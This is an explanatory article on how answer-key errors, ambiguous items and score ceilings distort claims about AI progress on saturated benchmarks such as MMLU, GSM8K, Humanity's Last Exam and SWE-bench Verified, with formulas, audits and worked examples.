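# How answer-key errors and score ceilings distort trend claims on saturated AI benchmarks

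## Benchmark scores, answer keys and the two kinds of ceiling

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure and compare what AI models can do. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers, researchers and governments use the scores to choose between models and to judge how fast the technology is advancing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within months or years of release, meaning that the best models all score near the top and the line on a chart of scores goes flat. This flattening comes partly from the models and partly from the test. Official answers are sometimes wrong, and once a model can answer a test's hardest question, further improvement doesn't show in its score. Both defects affect what a chart of scores can show about the pace of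 AI progress.

### Items, keys and bad items

Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item and has an answer key, which may be a letter, a number, a reference text or, for programming tasks, a suite of tests that the model's code has to pass. A grader, usually a short program but sometimes another language model, compares the response with the key and records a pass or a fail. The headline figure is accuracy, which *New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, describes as the proportion of correct outputs across a benchmark's items. A model that passes 170 of 200 items therefore has an accuracy of 85%. NIST distinguishes between how well the model does on these particular 200 items (benchmark accuracy) and how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions (generalized accuracy). In practice, an output counts as correct if it agrees with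 the key, and the key can be wrong.

Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab sort flawed items into three groups, which are those with wrong answer keys, ambiguous questions and faulty grading. In each case a model can be right and still fail, as some invented examples show. An item that asks how many prime numbers lie between 10 and 20 has a wrong key if its writer counted 15 along with 11, 13, 17 and 19 and entered five instead of four. An item that asks how many days there are from 3 March to 10 March is ambiguous, because a reader who subtracts gets seven and a reader who counts both end dates gets eight, but the key allows only seven. An item that asks in which year the First World War ended is wrongly graded if the grader accepts only the bare string "1918" and rejects "It ended in 1918". The Stanford group's own example of faulty grading is a grader that accepts "4" and rejects "$4.00".

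All three are bad items. The fraction of a benchmark's items that are bad is the bad-item share, written ε.

### Two ceilings

The answer-key ceiling is the expected score of a model that answers every valid item correctly. If no correct response can pass a bad item, that score is 1 − ε, where ε is the share of bad items, so a test with 10% bad items has a ceiling of 90%. The ceiling can be somewhat higher, because a model may pass some bad items by choosing the reading the item's author intended or by making the same mistake as the author. Measured shares of bad items differ widely between benchmarks, so no single ceiling applies to all of them.

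The difficulty ceiling is the level of ability above which a test has no items hard enough to tell models apart. Ho and colleagues give the example of o1 and o3, two OpenAI reasoning models. Both would probably get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense sentence puzzles. But o3 comes out clearly ahead when they combine results from many benchmarks.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put the mechanism into a formula. The power of an item to separate the leading models is

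d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the capability of the best current models, and z, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the item has leaked into training data or developers have tuned their models to it. The function φ has a single peak at zero. An item does most to separate models when its difficulty matches their ability. If θ is far below c, every leading model passes and the item adds the same point to every score. If θ is far above c, every model fails, which is equally uninformative. As c rises, the useful items are those at the hard end, and once c has moved well past the hardest item the test has nothing left to separate the leaders with. Esposito and Zhang assume this shape and do not estimate it from data, though it is hard to see how a pass/fail test could behave very differently. Their formula has no term for a wrong key. In a table of results,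 an item that every strong model fails because of its key looks just like an item that lies far above the frontier.

A low pass mark can produce a difficulty ceiling even where the task has no upper limit. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Hu (2026) re-scored published runs on ALE-Bench, whose programming problems yield a contest score rather than a right or wrong answer. The contest scores separated the top ten systems. When Hu reduced each run to a pass or fail against the median human contestant, the ten tied, although nearly half the runs had beaten that human. Hu argues that raising the pass mark only moves the ceiling, and that giving credit in proportion to the result removes it.

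The two ceilings can occur together, as in an invented chemistry test of 100 items. Ninety items are valid, all at first-year university level. The other ten are bad items that no correct response passes. Four models, A to D, appear a year apart, each more capable than the last.

| Model | Published score | After repair of the ten bad items | After repair and 100 new research-level items |
|---|---|---|---|
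| A | 63% | 70% | 35% |
| B | 81% | 90% | 47% |
| C | 90% | 100% | 60% |
| D | 90% | 100% | 85% |

The published scores rise by 18 points, then by 9, then not at all. Repairing the key lifts the flat stretch from 90% to 100% but leaves it flat, because C and D both answer everything on the test. Only the new items separate them. On the enlarged test the yearly gains are 12, 13 and 25 points, so the apparent halt has become an apparent speed-up. (How large a speed-up depends on how hard the new items are, so the last column does not settle the pace of progress either.)

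A second test might have 100 valid items, of which ninety are easy and ten are too hard for both C and D. Both would again score 90%. They would also both score 90% on the first test if D were no better than C. A chart of the published scores would look the same in all three cases.

Real benchmarks contain both kinds of item. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, pooled 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks that test models on images and text together, and ran 12 models of very different strength on all of them. Average accuracy was above 90% on 49.7% of the items, so about half the pool barely separated the models. All 12 models failed 695 other items. The researchers checked these by hand and found 27.8% of them, roughly 190, defective. The other 500 or so may just be hard, but pass/fail results alone don't distinguish them from the defective ones.

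### Saturation and how common it is

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic study of saturation so far, defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the benchmark allows in practice. People sometimes use the word more loosely, for any test on which models have reached human level. The study's definition leaves out human performance because models can pass the human level and still differ measurably from one another. If the top models' scores are indistinguishable but far from any ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated, and a better generation of models may spread the scores out again.

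To put a number on this they built a saturation index from leaderboard scores. It uses the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of items n:

SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the statistical uncertainty in the gap between first and fifth place, R is the gap divided by SE, and S runs from near 0 (the leaders are well apart) to 1 (they are tied). On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the top five scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%. The gap is 1 point and SE is about 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and S is 0.92. Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of 2,500 expert questions, had a gap of 11.4 points and an S of 0.22.

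The index has no term for the ceiling and uses the highest observed score instead, which makes the second condition true almost by definition. A high index therefore means that the leading models are tied, whatever the reason. LiveBench, a test whose makers regularly replace its questions, got an index of 0.99 with its best models at only about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe that case as stagnation.

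The index also uses √n where the textbook formula for the standard error uses n. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root to keep a few very large test sets from dominating the comparison, but it also makes the uncertainty much larger. With n, the MATH-500 scores would give an index of about 0.14, in the "low" band. The ranking of benchmarks is more robust to this choice than any count of saturated ones. When the researchers used n for all their benchmarks, the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands.

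Akhtar and colleagues nonetheless found high saturation in nearly half of the benchmarks they studied. They collected candidates from 61 reports by the major developers and from highly cited papers, and kept 60 text-only benchmarks with usable leaderboards. Of these, 29 had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7), and 14 of the 29 were in the very high band (at least 0.9). The worked examples use models from 2025, such as o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5, and the top scores on some tests have moved closer together since. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the top five scores in that data still ranged from 82.9% to 87.7%. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes GPQA as "clearly saturated", along with many other classic tests of scientific, mathematical and coding reasoning.

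The study also examined which benchmark properties are associated with saturation. It classed 42.9% of benchmarks from the previous two years as saturated, against 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this raw trend is not statistically significant. In a regression on all the properties, age and the number of items had the most consistent associations with the index. The association with the number of items is partly arithmetic, because the formula includes n and a larger n lowers the index.

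Expert-written tests were less saturated than others of comparable age, but some of the difference may still be due to age, since the crowdsourced tests in the sample are older on average. Keeping the test data private made no visible difference to saturation, contrary to a common belief among benchmark designers. This is weak evidence, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, and a sample that small could easily miss a moderate protective effect.

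The finding most relevant to the two ceilings is that the 40 of the 60 benchmarks with documented quality problems were more saturated than the other 20. The problems ranged from mislabelled answers and ambiguous questions to test items that had leaked into training data. The 40 were also older, averaging 51.5 months against 30.9, and the researchers could not establish which factor drives which. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), a paper on multiple-choice tests, criticises *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* on the grounds that leaderboard comparisons do not diagnose the causes of saturation inside the dataset. The criticism is fair, because two scores and an item count can show that the leaders are tied, but finding out why requires looking at the items.

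### What a flat line can mean

A trend claim is a statement about the speed or direction of AI progress based on scores over time, such as "Progress has slowed since last year". A recent example comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

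Statisticians call the problem at the top of a test censoring. A measurement is censored when the observer knows only that a quantity lies above (or below) some limit. A thermometer whose scale ends at 50 °C shows 50 on every hotter day, so that reading should be recorded as "at least 50". Model D's perfect score on the repaired chemistry test is censored in the same way. Statistical methods for such data, including the Tobit model, depend on knowing which readings are at the limit, and bad items make that harder to know. An analyst who believes the limit is 100% will treat a score of 90% as an exact measurement, when 90% may already be the limit and the score only a lower bound.

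A flat line at the top of a chart can mean that the models have stopped improving, that the key is wrong on the items that remain, or that the test has run out of hard items while the models went on improving. More than one of these may be true. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a test of sorting scanned documents by type, notes that a score of 98.8% shows the task is nearly solved only if the remaining 1.2% error reflects the difficulty of the task. On that test, successive generations of one model family differ by 0.19 to 0.82 points, while each defect quantified in the audit shifts accuracy by several points.

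Someone who overlooks the ceilings may announce a slowdown that happened only on the test. Someone who sees the top models bunched near the maximum score may wrongly conclude that they have mastered the skill. In their slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) regard this second mistake as the worst case when the benchmark has known validity problems, because people become falsely confident that a question about capability is settled. The same ambiguity affects safety decisions. If a developer treats 95% on some test as the mark of a dangerous capability, and faulty items keep every model from scoring above 90%, then no model will reach that threshold, however capable it becomes.

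## How wrong and ambiguous items lower and bend a score

A model's score on a flawed test is a weighted average of its accuracy on the valid items and its hit rate on the bad ones. Let ε be the share of bad items, c the model's accuracy on valid items, and m the chance that its response matches the key on a bad item. (This c is not the capability c in Esposito and Zhang's formula.) On a test of n items the model can expect to pass c(1 − ε)n valid items and mεn bad ones. Dividing the total by n gives the score:

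s = (1 − ε)c + εm

A model that answers every valid item correctly has c = 1, so the answer-key ceiling is

1 − ε + εm

With 6% bad items, the ceiling is 94% if m is zero and 97% if m is one half. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used the same kind of average to calculate how image classifiers would perform on test sets with increasing shares of mislabelled pictures.

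A leaderboard shows only s. Calculating c = (s − εm)/(1 − ε) requires both ε and m. Auditors usually estimate ε but not m, although m can matter just as much.

### What a response earns on a bad item

The value of m depends on what is wrong with the item. If the key lists C but the right answer is B, a strong model that reliably works out B fails every time, and m is close to zero. Other items force even a perfect solver to guess. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) includes a high-school maths item about a curve "given parametrically by the equations", with the equations missing. With four options, m is about one quarter. If two answers are defensible and the key allows only one, m is about one half. If a lax test passes incomplete work, m is near 1, and the bad item raises the score rather than lowering it.

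The table applies these values to a test with 6% bad items on which a model has scored 93%.

| Fault in the bad items | m | Ceiling | Accuracy on valid items if the score is 93% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong key, strong model | 0 | 94% | 98.9% |
| Missing information, four options | 0.25 | 95.5% | 97.3% |
| Two defensible answers | 0.5 | 97% | 95.7% |
| Lax test | 1 | 100% | 92.6% |

So the same published score, with the same ε, is compatible with error rates on valid items from 1.1% to 7.4%.

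Data from Vendrow and colleagues give a rough estimate of m on real items. They took 300 items from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and inspected every item that at least one of several models had failed. They removed 26 as badly written and corrected the key of one more. The models they tested averaged 10.1 errors on the original items and 5.2 on the cleaned set. The 27 flawed items therefore account for about 5 errors per model, so the models passed about 22 of them, and m was about 0.8. On SVAMP, a set of simpler arithmetic problems, the same subtraction (30 flawed items, 18.8 errors falling to 4.3) puts m at about 0.5. Both figures are probably too low, because the method misses any flawed item that every model passed.

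In GSM8K, 9% of the sample was flawed, so assuming m = 0 would put the ceiling at 91%, below the average model's score of 96.6%. With m = 0.8, the ceiling is about 98%.

Lax grading is harder to notice because people rarely investigate answers marked correct. *When the Test Stops Telling the Truth* (Ghosh, 2026) cites figures for Minerva, a 2022 mathematics model, on competition problems graded only on the final answer. The share of right answers reached by wrong reasoning was under 5% on the easiest problems and 30% on the hardest. If the test is meant to measure reasoning, those passes are undeserved, and they are concentrated among the hard items that still separate good models.

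### How m changes as models improve

On a multiple-choice item with a wrong key, m falls as ability rises. Suppose the item has K options and the key marks one of the K − 1 wrong ones at random. A model that knows the answer never matches the key. A model that doesn't know it picks some wrong option, which is the one in the key with probability 1/(K − 1). If the model errs as often on these items as on valid ones,

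m = (1 − c)/(K − 1)

With four options, m is 0.25 for a pure guesser (c = 25%), 0.05 for a model with c = 85%, and 0 for a perfect model. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024), a paper on training with unreliable labels, contains a lemma equivalent to this simple formula, with an extra covariance term for keys whose errors are spread unevenly. Wrong keys raise a model's recorded error more than the formula predicts if they are concentrated on questions it would have got right, and less if they are concentrated on questions it would have failed anyway.

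Bad items can therefore make the weaker of two models score higher. For example, suppose 10% of a test's items are bad. Model A has c = 97% and m = 0.30, because it tends to make the same mistakes as the question writers, while model B has c = 99% and m = 0.05. A scores 90.3% and B scores 89.6%. Such a reversal can happen only when the models are already close. In this example, it would disappear if B led by more than 2.8 points on the valid items.

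How often this happens in practice is uncertain. The best recent measurement is in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, for which Guo (2026) tested 103 image classifiers on part of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of photographs chosen because an earlier model had misclassified them. About half of the best classifier's errors (51%) were on photographs for which the benchmark accepted no correct label. Guo suggests that strong models may be affected most, since more of their errors can fall on such photographs. But wrong keys had also helped the best classifier. When Guo accepted only objects that human annotators had found in the picture, 26% of its errors became correct, and 13% of its passes became errors because it had named objects that weren't there. Its accuracy rose by 1 point, from 64.3% to 65.3%, and the confidence interval for the change included zero.

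Northcutt and colleagues found that m rose with ability. They ranked 34 classifiers using only ImageNet photographs whose wrong labels human reviewers had corrected. NASNet-large came first when scored against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. They suggest that large networks learn the labellers' systematic mistakes, or that developers chose the networks' designs by their scores on the original labels, but they did not test either explanation. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) had already warned that high accuracy on a supposedly independent test set may only mean that a method has fitted the systematic noise.

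The value of m seems to depend on whether a model has had a chance to learn the key's mistakes. It has no chance to learn a typo in a new, private test, so m should fall. But m can rise if the people who labelled the training data had the same habits as those who labelled the test, or if the errors have been in circulation for years. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces faulty GSM8K and MMLU-Pro items into later benchmarks that inherited them unchanged, sometimes in many variants.

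### Points, log-odds and error rates

Suppose a test has 6% bad items, m is zero, and accuracy on valid items rises from 95% for one model to 99% for its successor. Errors on valid items fall fivefold, from 5% to 1%. The published scores are 0.94 × 95% = 89.3% and 0.94 × 99% = 93.1%, so recorded errors fall only from 10.7% to 6.9%, a factor of 1.5.

Answer-key errors hardly distort the gain in percentage points. The true gain is 4 points and the recorded gain is 3.8, because each point of c adds 1 − ε points to s when m is constant. (If m falls as in the multiple-choice formula, each point adds 0.92 instead of 0.94.) A faulty key therefore makes a trend line drawn in points a few per cent less steep and lowers its ceiling, but does not bend it.

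Analysts often prefer log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), because percentage points run out near the top of a test. This scale stretches the ends, so that going from 95% to 98.1% counts for as much as going from 50% to 73%. In the example, the log-odds of accuracy on valid items rise by 1.65 and the log-odds of the published score by 0.47, so more than two thirds of the gain has disappeared. When m is zero, a small step in the log-odds of c shows up in the log-odds of s multiplied by

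(1 − c)/(1 − s)

which is the true error rate divided by the recorded one. The factor is 0.94 at c = 50%, 0.47 at 95% and 0.14 at 99%. A scale that people adopt to see progress near the ceiling is therefore much more sensitive to bad items than the one it replaces.

The same distortion affects ratios of error rates. The next table shows an invented series of models whose errors on valid items halve every year, with ε = 6% and m = 0 as before.

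| Year | Errors on valid items | Recorded errors | Reduction in recorded errors since last year | Share of failures due to bad items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 43.6% | – | 14% |
| 2 | 20% | 24.8% | 43% | 24% |
| 3 | 10% | 15.4% | 38% | 39% |
| 4 | 5% | 10.7% | 31% | 56% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 8.4% | 22% | 72% |
| 6 | 1.25% | 7.2% | 14% | 84% |

Progress is steady, but the yearly reduction in recorded errors shrinks from 43% to 14%, so someone who fitted a curve to those errors would report a slowdown.

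The last column follows from the score formula. Bad items cause a fraction ε(1 − m) of all responses to fail, and the total fraction of failures is 1 − s, so their share of the failures is

ε(1 − m)/(1 − s)

As models improve, the denominator shrinks, while the numerator stays the same if m is constant and grows if m falls. Guo's counts on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs follow this pattern closely. Of all the photographs, 11.1% are mislabelled, compared with 28% of those that one ordinary classifier fails and 61% of those that 66 classifiers all fail. Together, the 66 act like one much stronger model that passes a photograph if any of them does. All 66 failed only about a fifth of the mislabelled photographs, but fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones.

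The share of errors caused by flawed items differs from test to test. Vendrow and colleagues attribute 77% of the models' errors on SVAMP and 48% on GSM8K to flawed items, but only 5% on a sample of high-school maths items from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Only 2 of the 270 items in that sample were bad, and the models still failed many valid ones. It is therefore a mistake to dismiss the last few per cent of errors on an old test as noise. On the cleaned GSM8K items, DeepSeek-R1 made 1 error and Mistral Small made 19. Flawed items caused about 5 more errors per model on average, and adding 5 to both counts would reduce the ratio between them from 19 to 1 to about 4 to 1.

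### Unequal shares of bad items

Bad items can make up a small share of a whole test but a large share of one part of it. In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated scoring a radiology model that makes no mistakes against labels that a language model had extracted from written reports. Of 10,000 simulated patients, 1,000 have the disease. If the labelling model finds all of these but also wrongly marks 10% of the healthy patients as ill, it adds 900 false positives, for a total of 1,900 "ill" labels. These errors are 9% of all labels but 47% of the "ill" labels. The radiology model agrees with only the 1,000 correct "ill" labels, so its measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients that it detects, is 53%.

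A comparison between two parts of a test can then show a difference that is not there. Researchers had repeatedly found that language models do worse at maths word problems in some languages than in others. *Mind the Gap… or Not?* (2025) reports that most of this gap disappears once the translated items and the way answers are evaluated are corrected. Comparisons over time can mislead in the same way if the mix of items changes between editions of a test.

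### Sampling error

A finite test also adds chance variation. If a model has a true pass rate s on questions of a certain kind, its score on n of them has a standard error of

√[ s(1 − s)/n ]

GPQA Diamond, the most widely used part of the GPQA science test, has 198 items. At a score of 93%, the standard error is 1.8 points and the usual 95% interval runs from about 89.4% to 96.6%. With ε = 6% and m = 0, the lower end corresponds to a model that gets one valid item in twenty wrong, and the upper end is above the 94% ceiling. A score of 93% therefore can't show whether the model still makes mistakes on valid items. *The Verification Tax* (2026) compared published scores of models from the GPT-4 generation and found no statistically significant difference on GPQA Diamond within any of three pairs.

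Bad items also make comparisons noisier. On 198 items with a clean key, the improvement from 95% to 99% would be 2.3 times its standard error, enough for most analysts to call it real. With 6% bad items, the recorded improvement, from 89.3% to 93.1%, is only 1.3 times its standard error. Both calculations treat the two scores as independent, as a reader with only the published scores must. A reader with item-level results can make a more precise paired comparison, in which the bad items drop out because both models fail them, but few developers publish those results.

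### Scores above the ceiling

The ceiling is an expected score, so a perfect model can score above it. If such a model takes a fresh 198-item test drawn from a pool with 6% bad items, it will score 94% on average, with a standard error of 1.7 points because the number of bad items varies between draws. On a fixed test, it may still match some wrong keys by luck. ε is also an estimate, often from a small sample. *TamilEOT* (2026), which introduces a test of whether a caller speaking Tamil has finished talking, is unusually open about this. It estimates that its labels are 97.1% accurate and notes that a model scoring much above that would be agreeing with the labellers' errors, but the estimate is based on 197 clips and one listener.

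A score well above the ceiling, by more than chance allows, means that some input to the formula is wrong. Since c cannot exceed 1,

m ≥ (s − (1 − ε))/ε

which gives the smallest hit rate on bad items that could have produced the score. If that minimum is implausibly high, either the model has learnt the key or the graders pass work they shouldn't, or else the estimate of ε is too large. Ghosh takes the first view of MMLU and writes that beyond the ceiling a test largely measures who best fits its errors. That is correct only if the ceiling is in the right place.

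SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software repairs taken from public code repositories, and a hidden suite of tests grades each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found material flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass any of the flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the benchmark seemed nearly exhausted.

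About six weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online digest of the model's documentation. In a Hacker News discussion of OpenAI's article, one reader pointed out that this score looked impossible given the audit. By the inequality, m is at least 0.63, so even if the model solved every other task, it must have passed about 51 of the 82 flawed ones.

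Memorised keys are part of the explanation. OpenAI found that all the frontier models it probed could reproduce the official fix or details of the problem text for certain tasks, and that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. One of these required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description does not call for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a particular release of the software had added this parameter. But memorisation probably doesn't account for the whole jump. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of one part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), reports that the new model kept a substantial lead over others however strictly Anthropic filtered out tasks with signs of memorisation. Such a filter may miss cases like `edit_only`, where the model uses a memorised fact about the software without copying text.

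The ceiling may also have been too low. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of tasks are faulty, which would put the ceiling at 90–95%, in line with the new score. OpenAI's reviewers flagged tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model can sometimes pass an extremely difficult one. In one flagged task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions but an experienced programmer might guess. On such items m can rise with skill, without any leak. Another participant in the Hacker News thread linked to a report that many patches that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be accepted into the real projects. This suggests that lax grading allows some undeserved passes, though most of the flagged tasks have tests that are too strict.

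Before the 93.9% appeared, nobody knew where the top was. Akhtar and colleagues note that limited estimates of noise blur the line between a saturated benchmark and a stagnant one, and scores stuck around 80% could have been either. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion titled *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*, had a method for converting SWE-bench Verified scores into time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The rise from 80.8%, the score of Anthropic's previous model, to 93.9% moved the estimate from 6 hours to 34.4. The commenter had never published the method because, without a known saturation point, the results "could really be anything". (SWE-Bench Pro, the suggested replacement, raises the same question, since OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its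 tasks are broken and Claude Mythos Preview scored 77.8%.)

Estimates of the ceiling can disagree even more when the labels are matters of opinion. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) calculates how much of a model's error on GoEmotions, a test of recognising emotions in text, is unavoidable because human labellers disagree. For the best model, one method gives 39%, which would mean that most of the error is avoidable, and another gives 101%, which would mean that the model has already slightly passed the ceiling.

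Further evidence can sometimes show which explanation is right. A second audit tests ε, and reading the responses that passed reveals lax grading. The cleanest check for memorised keys is a new test of the same kind and difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* describes such a test for GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8% lower on it than on the original, while many of the leading ones barely dropped. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain those leading models' high hit rate on GSM8K's flawed items. They more probably read the ambiguous questions as the question writers intended.

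## What audits have found in widely used benchmarks

Measuring the bad-item share ε requires rechecking the items. Auditors have done this for several of the most cited benchmarks, and their headline figures range from about 6% to more than 30%. These figures are hard to compare because the auditors selected items differently and counted different things as errors.

### A random sample of MMLU

MMLU covers 57 subjects, including virology and law, with questions that students collected from free online sources. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) drew 100 questions at random from each subject, and 14 experts checked them. These 5,700 questions now form a dataset called MMLU-Redux. For each question, the expert checked whether the wording and options were clear, how many options were correct, and whether the key marked the correct one. Where possible, the experts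 also looked up the original source.

"Are We Done with MMLU?" estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. More than 9% of the examples examined were wrong, but the lower estimate comes from stratified sampling, which counts each subject in proportion to its size. In Virology, 57% of the sampled questions had errors, and about a third had a wrong answer key. One key says the best way to prevent Ebola outbreaks is to send European and American army teams to West Africa. More than 20% of the questions in Logical Fallacies and College Chemistry also had errors. Vendrow and colleagues found far fewer errors in high-school maths.

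Many of the errors came from copying. In College Chemistry, faulty parsing split multi-line questions, so part of the question became option A and option D disappeared. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. The law questions depend on US law but don't specify it.

Gema and colleagues then ranked models on five subjects with many errors, first on all the questions and then on only the valid ones. In Virology, Llama 3.1 405B moved from 16th place to first, but only about 43 of the sampled questions were valid, so a handful of answers could account for the jump. GPT-4's reported scores in Human Sexuality, 91% on all the questions and 43% on the valid ones, can't be right. At least 84% of the questions would have to be invalid to produce that gap, even if GPT-4 matched the key on every invalid question, and the worst subject had only 57% invalid questions.

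Models usually did worse on the bad questions than on valid ones. In Professional Law and Formal Logic, though, they matched the answer key about as often or more often. Gema and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised the questions. A simpler explanation for law is that a model that assumes US law will usually match a key that does the same.

The experts didn't always agree. Three of them checked the same questions in five subjects, and Gema and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On whether a question had an error, kappa was 1.0 in Formal Logic but only 0.64 in Human Sexuality. In a subject like Human Sexuality, the measured share of bad questions therefore depends partly on who checks them.

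### Questions chosen because models failed them

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes how the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built the test of the same name (HLE). They offered $500,000 in prizes and co-authorship of the paper for accepted questions. Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models. A question went to human reviewers only if the models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached the reviewers.

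Questions with wrong answer keys are more likely to pass this filter, because a model that gives the right answer to one is marked wrong. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and the models failed all of them. Those 3,500 questions would make up 27% of the 13,000 sent to reviewers, so even careful contributors could have produced a pool with many faulty questions.

The reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam all had graduate degrees, and each question received one to three reviews in the first round. Reviewers did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes. The makers paid a bounty for reported errors until March 2025 and, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, removed correctly flagged questions before finalizing the test at 2,500 questions.

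FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, noticed the remaining errors when it ran its agents on the chemistry and biology questions. Using human review and AI analysis, it concluded that published research directly contradicts the answers to 29% of the text-only questions in these subjects, give or take 3.7 points, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer is oganesson, of which laboratories have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, that some chemists doubt it is noble, and that papers on the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

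In response, a revision of *Humanity's Last Exam* reported a further expert review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25% when one expert's dissent was enough to count a question as flawed, a rule the paper describes as close to FutureHouse's method. The rule for combining opinions may therefore explain about 7 of the 11 points between the 18% estimate and FutureHouse's. Neither estimate is exactly ε, since a key can be right even if some paper contradicts it, and experts can agree on a wrong answer. The estimates also don't apply to the other subjects in the test.

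*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the main source for a figure that covers every subject. The team works at Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among those it tested. It checked all 2,500 questions in two stages. In the first, outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately, several models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts decided which questions passed. They passed 668 unchanged. In the second, two independent teams proposed repairs to the flawed questions, and in-house experts chose or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain "uncertain", for example because specialists could not agree or because the answer depends on non-standard assumptions.

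Not all of the 1,832 questions outside the first group, which make up 73% of the test, are bad items. Many of the revised questions had a fault only in the worked solution, which doesn't affect grading. The share of questions whose wording or answer changed is a better estimate, and it can be calculated from the scores Zhai and colleagues report for those questions and for all text-only questions. If nothing else changed, a model's gain on the whole test equals its gain on the changed questions multiplied by their share of the test. Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8 points overall and 29.9 points on the changed questions, so their share is 7.8/29.9, or 26%. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. The last column below uses the 26% to work out how each model did on the rest of the test.

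| Model | Whole test, before and after repair | Changed questions, before and after repair | Rest of the test (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 19.0% → 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 20.0% → 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 14.4% → 52.5% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 7.9% → 47.5% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% → 29.0% | 8.3% → 43.1% | 24% |

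The scores before repair directly measure m, the rate at which a model matches the key on bad items. They range from 8% to 20%, far below the roughly 80% estimated for GSM8K, and stronger models have higher rates. If a model solved every valid question and matched the key on 20% of the bad items, the original test's ceiling would be about 79%, or lower if some of the uncertain questions are also bad.

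Grok 4.1 passes 43% of the repaired questions but only 24% of the rest, so the repaired ones look easier. One reason may be the original filter, because models could fail an ordinary question with a wrong key just as they could fail a hard one with a correct key. Another is that the rest includes the 689 uncertain questions, on some of which any correct answer might be marked wrong. The repairs may also lean towards the answers that models give, because model output was part of the evidence at both stages. In that case the gains are partly circular. Zhai and colleagues point out that the models' confidence also matches their results much better after repair, as one would expect if the old keys had rejected correct answers. But repairs that favoured the models' answers would have the same effect.

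Some answer-key repairs are also open to dispute. One question concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. Test-takers must state how much of the draft is accepted when the same model does both jobs. The old answer was less than all of it, because different hardware routines round numbers differently. The new answer, exactly all of it, is correct in theory, but an engineer could defend the old one as what happens in practice.

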